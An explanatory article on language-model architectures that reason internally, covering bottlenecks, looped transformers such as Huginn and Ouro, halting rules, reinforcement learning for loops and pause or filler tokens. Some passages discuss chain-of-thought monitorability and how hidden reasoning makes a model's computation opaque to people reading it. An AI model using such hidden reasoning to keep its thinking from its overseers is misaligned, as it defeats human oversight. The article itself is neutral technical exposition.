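# Language model architectures that reason internally

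## What does a language model do when it predicts the next token, and where could it reason?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Nearly all the leading ones are transformers, a design from 2017, and they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Around 2022, researchers noticed that these models did far better on hard problems if they wrote out intermediate steps before the answer. These steps are called the model's chain of thought, and today's reasoning models get extra training in producing them.

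Another line of research moves some or all of that work inside the network, where it is done as arithmetic on long lists of numbers and produces no text. Researchers call this latent reasoning. "Neuralese" is an informal word for much the same thing, usually used to stress that people cannot read it directly. The designs vary a good deal, and it is hard to see what each one changes without first understanding how an ordinary language model works.

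### From tokens to a prediction

Given the input "The capital of France is", software first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. This vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 128,256 in Meta's Llama 3 models. The network then uses a table to look up a vector for each token, which is a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step pulls in information from earlier positions in the text, in proportions that depend on the content. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. The list of numbers at a position after a given layer is called a hidden state. By the last layer, the hidden state at "is" has more to do with what should come next than with the word "is" itself.

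To predict the next token, the network multiplies that last hidden state, h, by a matrix U that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

p(next token) = softmax(U h)

The computation from the input to these probabilities is one forward pass. A sampling routine then picks a single token, presumably "Paris", and adds it to the text. The next forward pass takes "Paris" as its newest input. A cache holds intermediate results for the earlier positions, so the model only has to run the new token through its layers.

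Sampling discards information the model has computed. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning in chess, describes the model computing a rich vector that then collapses into one word. If two continuations were about equally plausible, the network's first layer receives only the one that was sampled.

### Objective, output and architecture

People often say that a language model "just predicts the next token", conflating its training objective, output procedure and architecture. Latent reasoning is hard to follow without distinguishing the three.

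Start with the probability of a whole text x, made of tokens x₁ to xₙ. The chain rule of probability lets us write it as a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. This factorization holds exactly for any distribution over texts, and it does not specify how a machine should compute the factors.

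Next-token prediction trains a model to give each token of real text a high probability given the tokens before it, by minimising the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Latent Space* that this objective is defined over tokens, while the model computes in continuous vectors. Reasoning models then go through a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this stage treats the written steps much like internal activations, because the steps aren't graded directly and training shapes them only through their contribution to the rewarded answer.

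In autoregressive generation, a language model samples a token, appends it to the text, and runs again. During training, the whole text is already available, so the network can process all positions at once, each with the true preceding tokens as its input. This parallelism is a large part of why transformers became practical to train at scale.

The architecture is the network that computes the factors. It could have twelve layers or a hundred, or run the same layers twice. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) changes only the architecture, mixing the previous position's top hidden state into the vector for each newly sampled token. The network still samples ordinary tokens, and its training still minimises next-token loss, though over several passes through each text.

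Most latent-reasoning designs keep next-token prediction and autoregressive generation but change the network. The exceptions are models that revise a whole draft at once instead of generating it token by token, and some very small puzzle solvers that are not language models. So it is true that most of these systems only predict the next token, but we can infer very little from that about how much reasoning goes into the prediction.

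### Why writing steps down helps

Why chain of thought helps is a little puzzling at first. As Ge and Liao (2026) note in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, the model already holds the information internally, so writing it out should not add any knowledge.

A standard transformer applies the same number of layers to every token, whether the question is "what's 2+2" or, in Ge and Liao's example, a 30×30 maze. This limits its serial depth, the number of computation steps that must happen one after another. A problem in which each step depends on the previous result can require more steps than the layers can perform, and a longer prompt does not fix that. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes more input as making a transformer's computation wider but no deeper.

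One might object that attention already carries hidden information from one position to the next. It does, and a great deal of it. But it carries that information in one direction only. A hidden state at layer 20 can influence later positions at layer 21 and above, and can never reach their layer 5. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, lay out the two routes side by side:

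- through attention, from layer ℓ at one position to layer ℓ+1 at the same or a later position;
- through the sampled token, from the top layer at one position to the bottom of the next.

Only the sampled token carries information from higher layers back to lower ones. Wang and colleagues call the cached states "depth-frozen" because later tokens can use them only in layers above the one that produced them. The top layer's output is never cached.

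Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) give an example of this limitation in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash advised on dressing for a river bank. When then asked whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, it answered that he very likely would. Mozer and colleagues connect the mistake to earlier work on a smaller Google model, Gemma 2 9B, in which the vector for "bank" stayed ambiguous in the shallow layers and came to represent a river bank only in the deeper ones. If the meaning becomes clear at the sixth block of layers, the first five blocks can't use it when processing later words. Newer models make this particular mistake much less often, but their layers are still connected in the way that allows it.

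Tirosh and colleagues cite a more direct test. Some questions need two lookups in a row, such as finding the singer of a song and then the singer's mother. Models sometimes complete the first lookup at such a late layer that too few layers remain for the second. Researchers corrected up to 66% of these failures by inserting the late result at an earlier layer.

Writing a token avoids this problem. Once the model has written the singer's name, the name enters at the first layer, and every layer can process it. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues describe chain of thought as working memory.

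However, not every task with many steps needs many layers. For example, to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, a network doesn't have to go through the digits in order. It can combine neighbouring pairs in one layer, pairs of pairs in the next, and so on. Mozer and colleagues note that log₂ n layers are enough for n digits, so ten layers are enough for 1,024 digits. The formal limits of a single pass depend on which tasks have no such shortcut, which is a question for complexity theory.

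Information in the network flows only from shallow layers to deeper ones so that training can process all the words of a text at once. If a shallow layer needed the deep result from the previous word, it would have to wait for that result, and the network would have to process the text word by word. Generation already produces words one at a time, so the restriction has no benefit there, as Wang and colleagues observe.

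### The size of the bottleneck

Suppose a model has 64 layers and writes 100 tokens. Each token takes one forward pass, so the longest chain of dependent layer steps is 64 × 100 = 6,400, compared with 64 if the model answers in a single token.

But only one token returns to the bottom of the stack at each step. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token can carry at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as one token and about forty times as much as 100 tokens.

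Arguments for latent reasoning often use this comparison. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) opens with a version of it, 15 bits against 40,960. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, has another. The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* discusses the forecast's version and points out that information is lost in two stages, first when the network converts its hidden state into a distribution over tokens, and again when the sampler picks one.

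The vector's nominal capacity is 65,536 bits, but a model may not be able to use all of it. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a model can recover from one vector. They froze a language model and adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce a given passage from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens. It removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty about the text, or about 7% of the nominal capacity. The researchers optimised a new vector for each passage rather than taking one from an ordinary forward pass, and they put the usual limit for lossless compression by a trained encoder at around ten tokens per vector.

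Even the 7% may be an overestimate. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, repeated the exercise with a stricter standard, lengthening the passage one token at a time and requiring perfect reproduction. They still fitted an average of 1,438 tokens into one Llama-3.1-8B vector. They then tested whether models could use such vectors for other tasks. Placing one before a multiple-choice question lowered accuracy, even with the original passage still in the context, and performance collapsed almost completely on tasks where the model had to generate its answer. They think the vector steers the model into reciting the passage without giving it information it can use flexibly. If so, such a vector would not be much use for reasoning.

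*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), on compressing the output of software tools for AI agents, has a formula that makes the assumptions visible. The capacity of m vectors is

C = m · d · log₂ B

where d is the number of coordinates that effectively vary and B is the number of values a reader can tell apart in each. Putting in 4,096 coordinates and 65,536 values gives the headline figure. With 500 effective coordinates and 16 distinguishable values, to take made-up but not outlandish numbers, the same vector holds 2,000 bits. And the formula assumes that every combination of values can occur. What a model can use in practice depends on how well one part of the network writes the vector and how well another part reads it.

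The 17 bits are also a maximum, because most words in a text are fairly predictable from what precedes them. Tarasov and colleagues' vectors removed about 4,400 bits of uncertainty from those 1,438 tokens, or roughly three bits per token. The ratio of 4,000 to one therefore compares two maxima that real models do not come near. A gap probably remains, since 4,900 bits is still far more than any token can carry, but there is no reason to expect that closing it would improve reasoning 4,000-fold. When Wang and colleagues widened the channel in models with a billion parameters, the benefit was worthwhile but much smaller, about what a standard transformer gets from 1.5 times as much training text.

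Each "layer step" in the depth figure contains many operations in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. It gives an upper bound of 11,662 steps for a single forward pass of Google's Gemma 3 27B at the maximum input length. Longer inputs add a little depth because summing over more positions takes more rounds of addition, but doubling the input length adds only 20 steps.

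Opaque serial depth is the longest stretch of computation between two points that people can read. If we count every written token as readable, that stretch is one forward pass, however long the chain of thought is. Replacing 100 written tokens with 100 vectors that nobody can read makes it about 100 times longer.

### Where more computation can go

There are three main places to add internal reasoning.

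- **Over depth:** a looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times to each token before it makes a prediction.
- **Over extra positions:** the model takes additional steps along the sequence without writing a word, using either a filler token or a continuous thought, which is a hidden state that goes back in as input where a token would normally go.
- **Over a draft of the whole answer:** the network holds a provisional version of the full answer and revises it repeatedly before committing to it.

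Researchers have not agreed on names for these designs. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Beyond Language*, call looping "vertical" and extra positions "horizontal". Zhu and colleagues also call looping vertical, but use "horizontal" for networks that carry a running summary along the text, and they classify whole-draft revision separately. Mozer and colleagues sort designs by whether information recurs over depth, over steps in the sequence, or over both. Their scheme is more complicated, but unlike the other labels, it shows that looping makes the stack deeper while attention between positions still runs only from lower layers to higher ones. A looped model can therefore run out of depth on a long text, just as an ordinary one can.

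Some recent designs still write a token at every step but send a richer internal signal back down alongside it, without adding computation in any of these places. They include the full-bandwidth transformer and the networks in Tirosh and colleagues' paper and in *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026). Wang and colleagues state that this adds no serial depth in generation beyond what chain of thought already provides. Running 100 tokens through 64 layers still takes 6,400 layer steps. But the chain of computation no longer has to pass through the tokens to get back to the bottom layer. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure, nearly all of those 6,400 steps could then be opaque, even though the model still writes text throughout.

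## How does a looped transformer reason without writing?

Looping makes a transformer deeper without making it larger, because every extra pass through the repeated block reuses weights that are already in memory.

The idea is older than the transformer. In 2016 Alex Graves of Google DeepMind proposed adaptive computation time for recurrent networks, then the usual way to model text. After each internal step the network produced a halting probability, and it moved on to the next word once these probabilities added up to nearly one. Graves added a small training penalty for each step so that the network would learn to stop early. In 2018 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues combined this halting rule with a transformer that applied one layer repeatedly, and called it the Universal Transformer. For several years after that, researchers shared weights between layers mostly to save memory. Looping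 returned as a way to reason around 2025, when two research groups trained looped models large enough to compare with ordinary language models.

### One prediction in Huginn

The earlier of the two is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has a few input layers P, a core R that it repeats, and a few output layers C. A prediction takes four steps:

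1. The input layers turn the tokens x into vectors, e = P(x).
2. The software fills a starting state s₀ with random numbers, one vector for each position in the text.
3. The core combines e with the current state to compute a new state, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), and does this r times.
4. The output layers turn the final state into next-token probabilities, p = C(sᵣ).

Inside the core, a matrix merges the two vectors at each position, one from e and one from the state, into a single vector of the usual width. Four transformer layers then process it. These layers include attention, so each position can receive information from earlier positions again after its own state and theirs have changed.

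P and C have two layers each and the looped block has four, so Huginn has eight distinct layers. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, and with 64 loops it passes through 260. The serial depth of a forward pass is still limited, but the limit depends on the number of loops, r, which the user can choose when running the model.

Huginn starts from random numbers to train the loop to settle on the same final state wherever it begins, so that the answer depends only on the question. Such a loop would lose the question if e entered only once, as s₀, so Huginn supplies e again on every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which improves a guess through many small corrections. Someone fitting a line to data this way can begin with any line, but has to use the data to make each correction.

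*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) trained small looped models that begin from a rough draft of the prediction. The state settled for 99.7% of tokens when the loop received the draft on every pass, but for only 12.4% when it received the draft just at the start. Giving the draft only at the start also raised perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, from 34 to 52.

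### Training a loop

If Huginn had always run 32 loops in training, it might have worked only at 32. So its developers drew a new loop count at random for each small batch of text. The average was about 32, with most draws below that and a few far above it. The objective is the ordinary next-token loss, averaged over texts and over loop counts:

L(θ) = E_x E_r [ loss( m_θ(x, r), x′ ) ]

Here m_θ(x, r) is the model's prediction after r loops, and x′ is the same text shifted by one token. The method needs no worked examples of reasoning, because the model learns what to compute in the loops by training to predict text.

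Training relies on backpropagation, which works backwards from an error through the operations that produced it. The computer must store the intermediate results of all those operations, so memory use grows with every loop. Geiping and colleagues ran backpropagation through only the last eight loops. The earlier loops still run, but the training signal does not reach them directly. They still change during training because all the loops share one set of weights, so a correction learned at loop 32 also changes loop 1. The input layers are also trained, because e enters each of the last eight loops.

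Two full-scale runs failed before a third succeeded. In the first, the hidden states at different positions quickly became almost identical, because each loop mixes a little information between positions and dozens of loops mixed it completely. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state coming in from the previous loop, so its predictions were no better with 32 loops than with one. The third run rescaled the vectors at more points inside each layer and used a lower learning rate. It trained on 795 billion tokens and took about as much arithmetic as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters.

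### What more loops did for Huginn

Easy tasks needed few loops. On SciQ, a set of science questions that mostly require recall, Huginn scored 47% with one loop, 85% with four and 94% with sixteen. Using 32 loops did not improve the score further. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, it solved none with one loop and between 35% and 42% with 32, depending on how strict the marking was about answer format.

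The number of useful loops also depended on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no example questions. With one example it kept rising until about 20 loops, and with 25 or more examples until about 32. Geiping and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses the extra loops to extract more information from a longer context.

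They also trained a version of Huginn that passes through the core only once. After both models had trained on the same 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 10% of GSM8K and the single-pass model 2%. On SciQ they scored 81% and 73%, a much smaller relative difference. The looped model had done far more computation by then, so this comparison is weak evidence about efficiency. A more informative result is that Huginn's one-loop scores barely changed between 180 billion and 800 billion tokens, which means that nearly everything it learned in that time helped only when the core repeated.

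However, Huginn was also writing out its steps in the GSM8K test. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) suppressed the written steps by changing the model's instructions, then varied the number of loops. Even with extra loops, Huginn remained well below the accuracy it reached when it could write. At this size, at least, looping supplemented written reasoning but could not replace it.

Even when it came out, Huginn scored only about as well as the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and well below OLMo 2, which solved about two thirds of GSM8K. Its developers had enough computing time for only one large training run, and they had hardly tested the data mixture they used.

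### Ouro

The other model had a much larger budget. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, present Ouro, which comes in versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters. Both trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. (Rui-Jie Zhu, the first author, also led the survey of latent reasoning that the previous section drew on.)

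Ouro has a simpler loop. It repeats its whole stack of layers, 24 in the smaller model and 48 in the larger, up to four times. The input enters only at the start. After every loop, the model can make a next-token prediction, and a small gate turns the hidden state into a probability λₜ of stopping there. The probability that the model stops at exactly loop t is

p(t) = λₜ · (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₜ₋₁)

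and the final loop takes whatever probability is left over. Suppose the first three gate values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The exit probabilities for the four loops are then 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. When the model is in use, it stops as soon as the running total passes a threshold that the user sets. With a threshold of 0.5, it would stop after the second loop, where the total is 0.6.

During pretraining, the gate and the language model learn together. For each token they minimise

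Σₜ p(t) ℓₜ − β H(p)

where ℓₜ is the next-token loss after loop t. Each loop's loss therefore counts in proportion to the probability of stopping there. This sum would be unstable by itself. Later loops tend to predict slightly better, so training shifts probability towards them. They then receive more of the training signal and improve further, which attracts still more probability, until the model always runs to the last loop. The second term prevents this. H(p) is the entropy of the exit distribution, −Σₜ p(t) log p(t), and it is highest when the four loops are equally likely. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective favours an even spread.

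After pretraining, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and retrained the gate alone. For each token, they measured how much the next loop reduced the loss. The gate learned to continue if that reduction was above a small threshold and to stop otherwise.

The 1.4-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on many benchmarks. It matched Qwen3-4B on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, and beat it on GSM8K, 79% to 73%, but scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 67% to 73%. The larger Ouro scored 91% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, against 62% for Qwen3-8B, but scored lower than Qwen3-8B on MMLU and on writing code.

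These comparisons do not isolate the effect of looping, because the two families learned from different data. Ouro's later training stages contained a lot of maths, including questions with worked solutions. Four passes through 1.4 billion parameters also take roughly as much arithmetic per token as one pass through 5.6 billion, so matching a 4-billion-parameter model saves memory but not computation.

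Small controlled experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that looping doesn't help models store facts but can help them a great deal in combining facts. When trained to memorise invented biographies, looped and ordinary models stored about the same amount, close to two bits per parameter. The researchers then trained models on nested arithmetic without allowing written steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a three-layer network scored 11%, and looping those three layers four times raised the score to 92%. A network with twelve separate layers, which has the same depth as the looped network but four times the layer weights, scored only 35%. One plausible reason for the gap is that shared weights push the network to learn a single reusable operation, which separate layers would each have to learn again.

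Ouro's accuracy also depends on running it at about the depth it was trained on. The table shows scores for the 2.6-billion-parameter model. The ARC-Easy and MMLU scores are for the base model. The scores on OlympiadBench, a set of hard science and maths problems, are for a version fine-tuned to write a chain of thought.

| Loops | ARC-Easy | MMLU | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.4 | 51.6 | 19.0 |
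| 2 | 85.2 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 87.3 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| 4 (as trained) | 87.0 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| 6 | 86.7 | 73.8 | 69.2 |
| 8 | 86.5 | 72.2 | 39.3 |

Most of the benefit comes from the second loop, and three loops are nearly as good as four. Beyond four, the multiple-choice scores drop by a point or two, but the OlympiadBench score falls by almost half. Perhaps OlympiadBench suffers more because a long written solution gives small errors many chances to accumulate. Researchers call this kind of decline latent overthinking.

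### When to stop

A halting rule could let a model use one loop for easy tokens and four or forty for hard ones. Huginn can use such a rule with no extra training. Geiping and colleagues compared its predictions after successive loops and stopped once the difference fell below a small threshold. This lowered the score on a test of conversation quality only from 5.63 to 5.56. However, the loop counts did not obviously follow difficulty. Huginn stopped an average of 3.5 loops earlier on high-school mathematics than on moral scenarios. The rule stops the loops when a prediction settles, which can happen quickly on a hard question, whether or not the prediction is right.

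Ouro's gate is supposed to do better because it learns when to stop looping. On MMLU, at an average of 2.5 loops, it reached about 66% with its extra round of training and 64% without. But a simple rule that stops looping once the hidden state stops changing came within one or two points of the fully trained gate.

*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) questions whether the gate responds to difficulty. Depending on the threshold, most tokens in Ouro exit after the second or third loop, and neighbouring tokens usually exit at similar depths. The paper attributes this to the entropy term, which is applied to each token separately. If training pushes each token's exit probabilities towards 0.25 for each of the four loops, the cumulative probabilities are close to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A threshold of 0.45 then stops nearly every token at loop 2, and a threshold of 0.7 at loop 3,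 however hard the token is. Applying the term to the average over many tokens would avoid this, because easy tokens could exit after one loop and hard ones after four while the overall distribution stayed even.

In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) identify another problem with learned gates. The gate picks the exit when the model is in use, but during training its probabilities also multiply each loop's loss and so determine how much that loop's prediction counts. A poor result could therefore come from choosing the wrong exit, or from training a loop whose intermediate states don't give good predictions.

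To separate these, they trained small looped models on nested arithmetic without a gate, giving each loop a fixed weight in the loss. After training, they added a simple rule that stopped the loop when the gap between the two highest-scoring answers was large enough. With weights that favoured early loops, these models reached 99% accuracy at about 1.5 loops on average. Models with learned gates, trained with the same preference for early loops, needed at least 2.8 loops to reach 95% and never reached 98%.

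The gates in those models did give harder expressions a higher probability of later exits. Popescu and colleagues then froze the models and trained new gates for them. The new gates worked well on the models trained with fixed weights, but on the models that had been trained with a gate, they were no better than the old ones. So the problem was mostly in the states that training the model and gate together had produced.

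They couldn't retrain Ouro in this way, but they compared its gate with simple rules on six benchmarks at both model sizes. The best simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons and used fewer loops in seven, mostly by small margins. For now there is little reason to prefer a learned gate to stopping when the model is confident. Stopping early saves time with either method. On ARC-Easy, the gate cut the smaller Ouro from 4 loops to 2.5 and made it 1.6 times as fast, while accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.4%.

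Looping also takes more memory. As *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains, a standard cache stores each layer's results for every loop, so four loops need four times the space. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro needs all four sets while it reads the prompt, but can keep just the last loop's set while it generates text, with almost no loss on GSM8K and a two-point loss on MATH-500. Keeping only the first loop's set reduced the GSM8K score from 79% to 19%. If a token stops early, later tokens may need results from a loop it never ran. Huginn uses the earlier token's deepest available state instead, which works because every loop uses the same weights to read and write the cache.

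### Keeping the loop stable

Ouro was meant to have eight loops, but Zhu and colleagues cut this to four partway through pretraining, after the training loss spiked repeatedly. They suspected that small disturbances were growing with each loop and causing the spikes.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trace much of this instability to the way a loop combines its old state with the input. They write one pass as

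hₜ₊₁ = A hₜ + B e + R(hₜ, e)

where A controls how much of the old state carries over, B controls how the input enters, and R now stands for everything the transformer layers add. Leaving out R gives a linear system, and its behaviour depends on the size of A. If A multiplies some direction of the state by 1.1 on each pass, then after 32 loops that direction has grown 21-fold. If the factor is 0.9, the original value shrinks to about 3%. Adding the input to the state, as some looped models do, puts the factor at exactly 1, the edge of stability. Huginn's learned matrix puts no limit on it. In Prairie and colleagues' tests with models of Huginn's type, the runs that broke down had learned factors of 1 or more, and the ones that converged had stayed below 1.

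Their model, Parcae, makes such growth impossible in the linear part. Each factor is the exponential of a negative number, so it lies between 0 and 1 whatever values the model learns in training. Parcae trained successfully at five learning rates, the highest five times the lowest, while a Huginn-style model without additional normalisation converged only at the lowest. The fix also improved quality, with perplexity up to 6.3% lower than that of Huginn-style models of equal size. With 770 million parameters, Parcae scored 25.1 on Core, a collection of language benchmarks, while an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion scored 25.5.

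Attractor Models, the design that Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad introduce in *Solve the Loop*, treat the problem differently. If a good loop settles on a final state anyway, software can search for that state directly. An ordinary transformer first proposes a draft y₀ of the output vector. A smaller network T then refines it, and a numerical solver looks for a state y* that another pass would leave unchanged:

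y* = T(y*, y₀)

The solver stops when another pass would change the state by less than a set tolerance, so it needs no gate or fixed loop count. The gradient depends only on the final state, so training does not have to go back through the individual steps, and its memory use stays constant however many steps the solver takes. An approximation of the gradient that uses one step through T works nearly as well as the exact calculation. At 770 million parameters, the Attractor Model reached a perplexity of 12.1, compared with 12.5 for Parcae and 13.1 for a standard transformer, and used at least a quarter less training computation than Parcae.

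After training, though, the solver's refinement could be removed with little or no drop in performance, because the first draft was already very close to the final state. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization, and it makes the model cheaper to run. It also complicates the idea that looped models predict better because they do more computation before each word. Here the loop mainly helped train a better single-pass network, at least for ordinary text.

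### Flexible depth, and loops for existing models

Geiping and colleagues hoped that a looped model could go on improving with more loops at the time of use. Prairie and colleagues found a ceiling. The loss after T loops follows the curve

L(T) = L∞ + Z e^(−zT)

which falls quickly at first and then flattens out. It flattens near the average loop count in training, so a model trained at eight loops gains almost nothing from sixteen. The curve also stretches in proportion to the training depth. A model trained at twelve loops ends up with a lower loss than one trained at six, but takes about twice as many loops to get equally close to its own floor. In practice, then, depth is flexible mainly downwards, and someone who wants a deeper loop has to pay for it in training.

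LoopFormer (Jeddi, Ciccone and Taati, 2026) is a single looped transformer trained to run with different numbers of loops. It adjusts each pass to the size of the step it must take, so that a run with fewer loops makes the same overall progress in larger steps.

Developers can also add loops to an existing model, which avoids the expense of pretraining from scratch. Relaxed Recursive Transformers (2024) replace a standard model's separate layers with a shared block, then add a small set of corrections for each pass so that the passes can differ. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) tests retrofitted models of this general kind alongside Ouro, which was looped from the beginning. The larger Ouro is also partly a conversion, since Zhu and colleagues made it during pretraining by duplicating the smaller model's 24 layers. They report that this went more smoothly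 than it usually does in ordinary transformers, presumably because the layers had already learned to work in repetition.

### Why reinforcement learning has added little

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers produced much of the progress in models that write their reasoning. Zhu and colleagues tried it on Ouro after fine-tuning and got no significant improvement.

Some of the difficulty was practical. This kind of training requires the model to generate huge numbers of answers, and the software that does so quickly is designed for models in which every token takes the same path through the network. Ouro instead lets some tokens exit after fewer loops. Zhu and colleagues tried generating answers with all four loops and then computing the updates as if the model had stopped earlier, but the mismatch seems to have spoiled the training. When they fixed the loop count at four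 throughout, training ran normally, but the model still did no better than before. They suspect that such small models had little left to gain after fine-tuning on 8.3 million examples.

Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, think the training objective is at fault. The usual method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and marks each as right or wrong. It then gives each answer an advantage,

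A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely. In a looped model, "more likely" refers only to the prediction after the last loop. The training signal can still reach earlier loops by backpropagation, but it has to pass through all the later ones first. Their alternative, RLTT, uses the prediction available after every loop. Where GRPO multiplies the advantage by log P⁽⁴⁾, the log-probability of a token after loop 4, RLTT multiplies it by a weighted sum over all the loops:

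A · Σₜ ωₜ log P⁽ᵗ⁾, with weights ωₜ that add up to 1

RLTT trains the early loops to predict the tokens that appeared in successful answers, so the model learns to reach those predictions sooner. People describe this as rewarding latent thoughts, which is slightly misleading because RLTT can't measure whether an intermediate state contains good reasoning.

On the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro, RLTT raised MATH-500 accuracy to 86%, compared with 79% for GRPO and 76% before either was applied. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the figures were 33%, 17% and 13%. The AIME has only 30 questions, so the gap between the two methods is five problems, but RLTT also beat GRPO on most of the other benchmarks, including several outside mathematics. GRPO also helped a little in these experiments, which suggests that the earlier failure was not entirely due to the objective.

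These results depend heavily on the limit on answer length, which Williams and Tureci set at 3,072 tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the same Ouro model had scored 65% on the 2024 AIME before any reinforcement learning, and the short limit is probably the main reason it scored only 13% here. Much of RLTT's advantage therefore comes from finishing answers within the limit. Williams and Tureci acknowledge this and call the use of fewer tokens the method's main strength. On MATH-500, RLTT still led GRPO at limits of up to 4,096 tokens, but they did not test the much longer answers that reasoning models normally write.

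The written answers became shorter during training, even though the reward did not depend on length. If the loops now do reasoning that the model used to write down, this saves money but leaves people less reasoning to read.

Others have tried to reward the loops more directly. Williams and Tureci describe a 2025 method called LSRL, which decodes Huginn's intermediate states into text and has another language model grade them. It gained about four points on GSM8K but required calling an outside model throughout training. *LoopRPT* (2026) moves reinforcement learning into pretraining, where it checks the looped model's predictions against the next token of ordinary text. This provides far more problems than any collection of maths questions.

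## Can a model think silently between words?

Looping gives a model more layers at each position in the text. Another option keeps the same layers and adds positions between the question and the answer. The simplest designs put a blank token in each added position. Others let the model fill these positions with words the user never sees, or train the model on written steps and then remove them.

### Pause tokens

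In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added a pause token to a model's vocabulary, and the model learns the token's vector during training. During use, software appends ten or fifty copies of the token to the question, ignores the model's predictions at those positions, and reads the answer after the last one.

Pauses let a model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add sequential steps. Suppose a 24-layer model receives a question of 20 tokens. Each layer computes 20 vectors before the first word of the answer, or 30 if ten pauses follow the question. The extra vectors can attend to different parts of the question and hold intermediate results. But every pause enters the network as the same vector, whatever the model has computed so far, so the network can process all 30 positions at once. The longest chain of dependent steps is still 24 layers. Writing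 ten words instead would extend it to roughly 240.

Goyal and colleagues trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on web text. For some of the models, they inserted pause tokens at random positions in the pretraining text, so that pauses made up about a tenth of each sequence. They left predictions of the pause tokens out of the training loss, because the pauses serve only to delay the model's output and the model doesn't need to produce them.

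The larger model, when pretrained and fine-tuned with pauses, beat an ordinary one on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, and by up to 8 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. On GSM8K it rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Adding pauses only in fine-tuning raised scores on about five tasks, by smaller amounts, and lowered the score on GSM8K. Appending full stops to a model's input had no effect if the model had never trained with pauses. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, and that fine-tuning can't easily undo this bias.

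More pauses are not always better, either. Ten was the best number for GSM8K, and fifty wiped out the gain.

Pauses are expensive to adopt because they require special pretraining, and most developers start from an existing model. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) returns to the cheaper approach of adding pauses during fine-tuning and compares four ways of choosing where to insert them in the training answers.

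### What a row of dots can compute

Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 didn't benefit from meaningless filler either. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) asked whether transformers can't use filler or just don't normally learn to. They trained a small four-layer model with 34 million parameters on puzzles where the extra parallel computation filler allows should help.

In their main puzzle, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, ignoring tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A list of twelve strings contains 220 triples, but the work is easy to divide. In one layer, each dot can add a different pair, and the next layer can check whether any other string completes one of the pairs.

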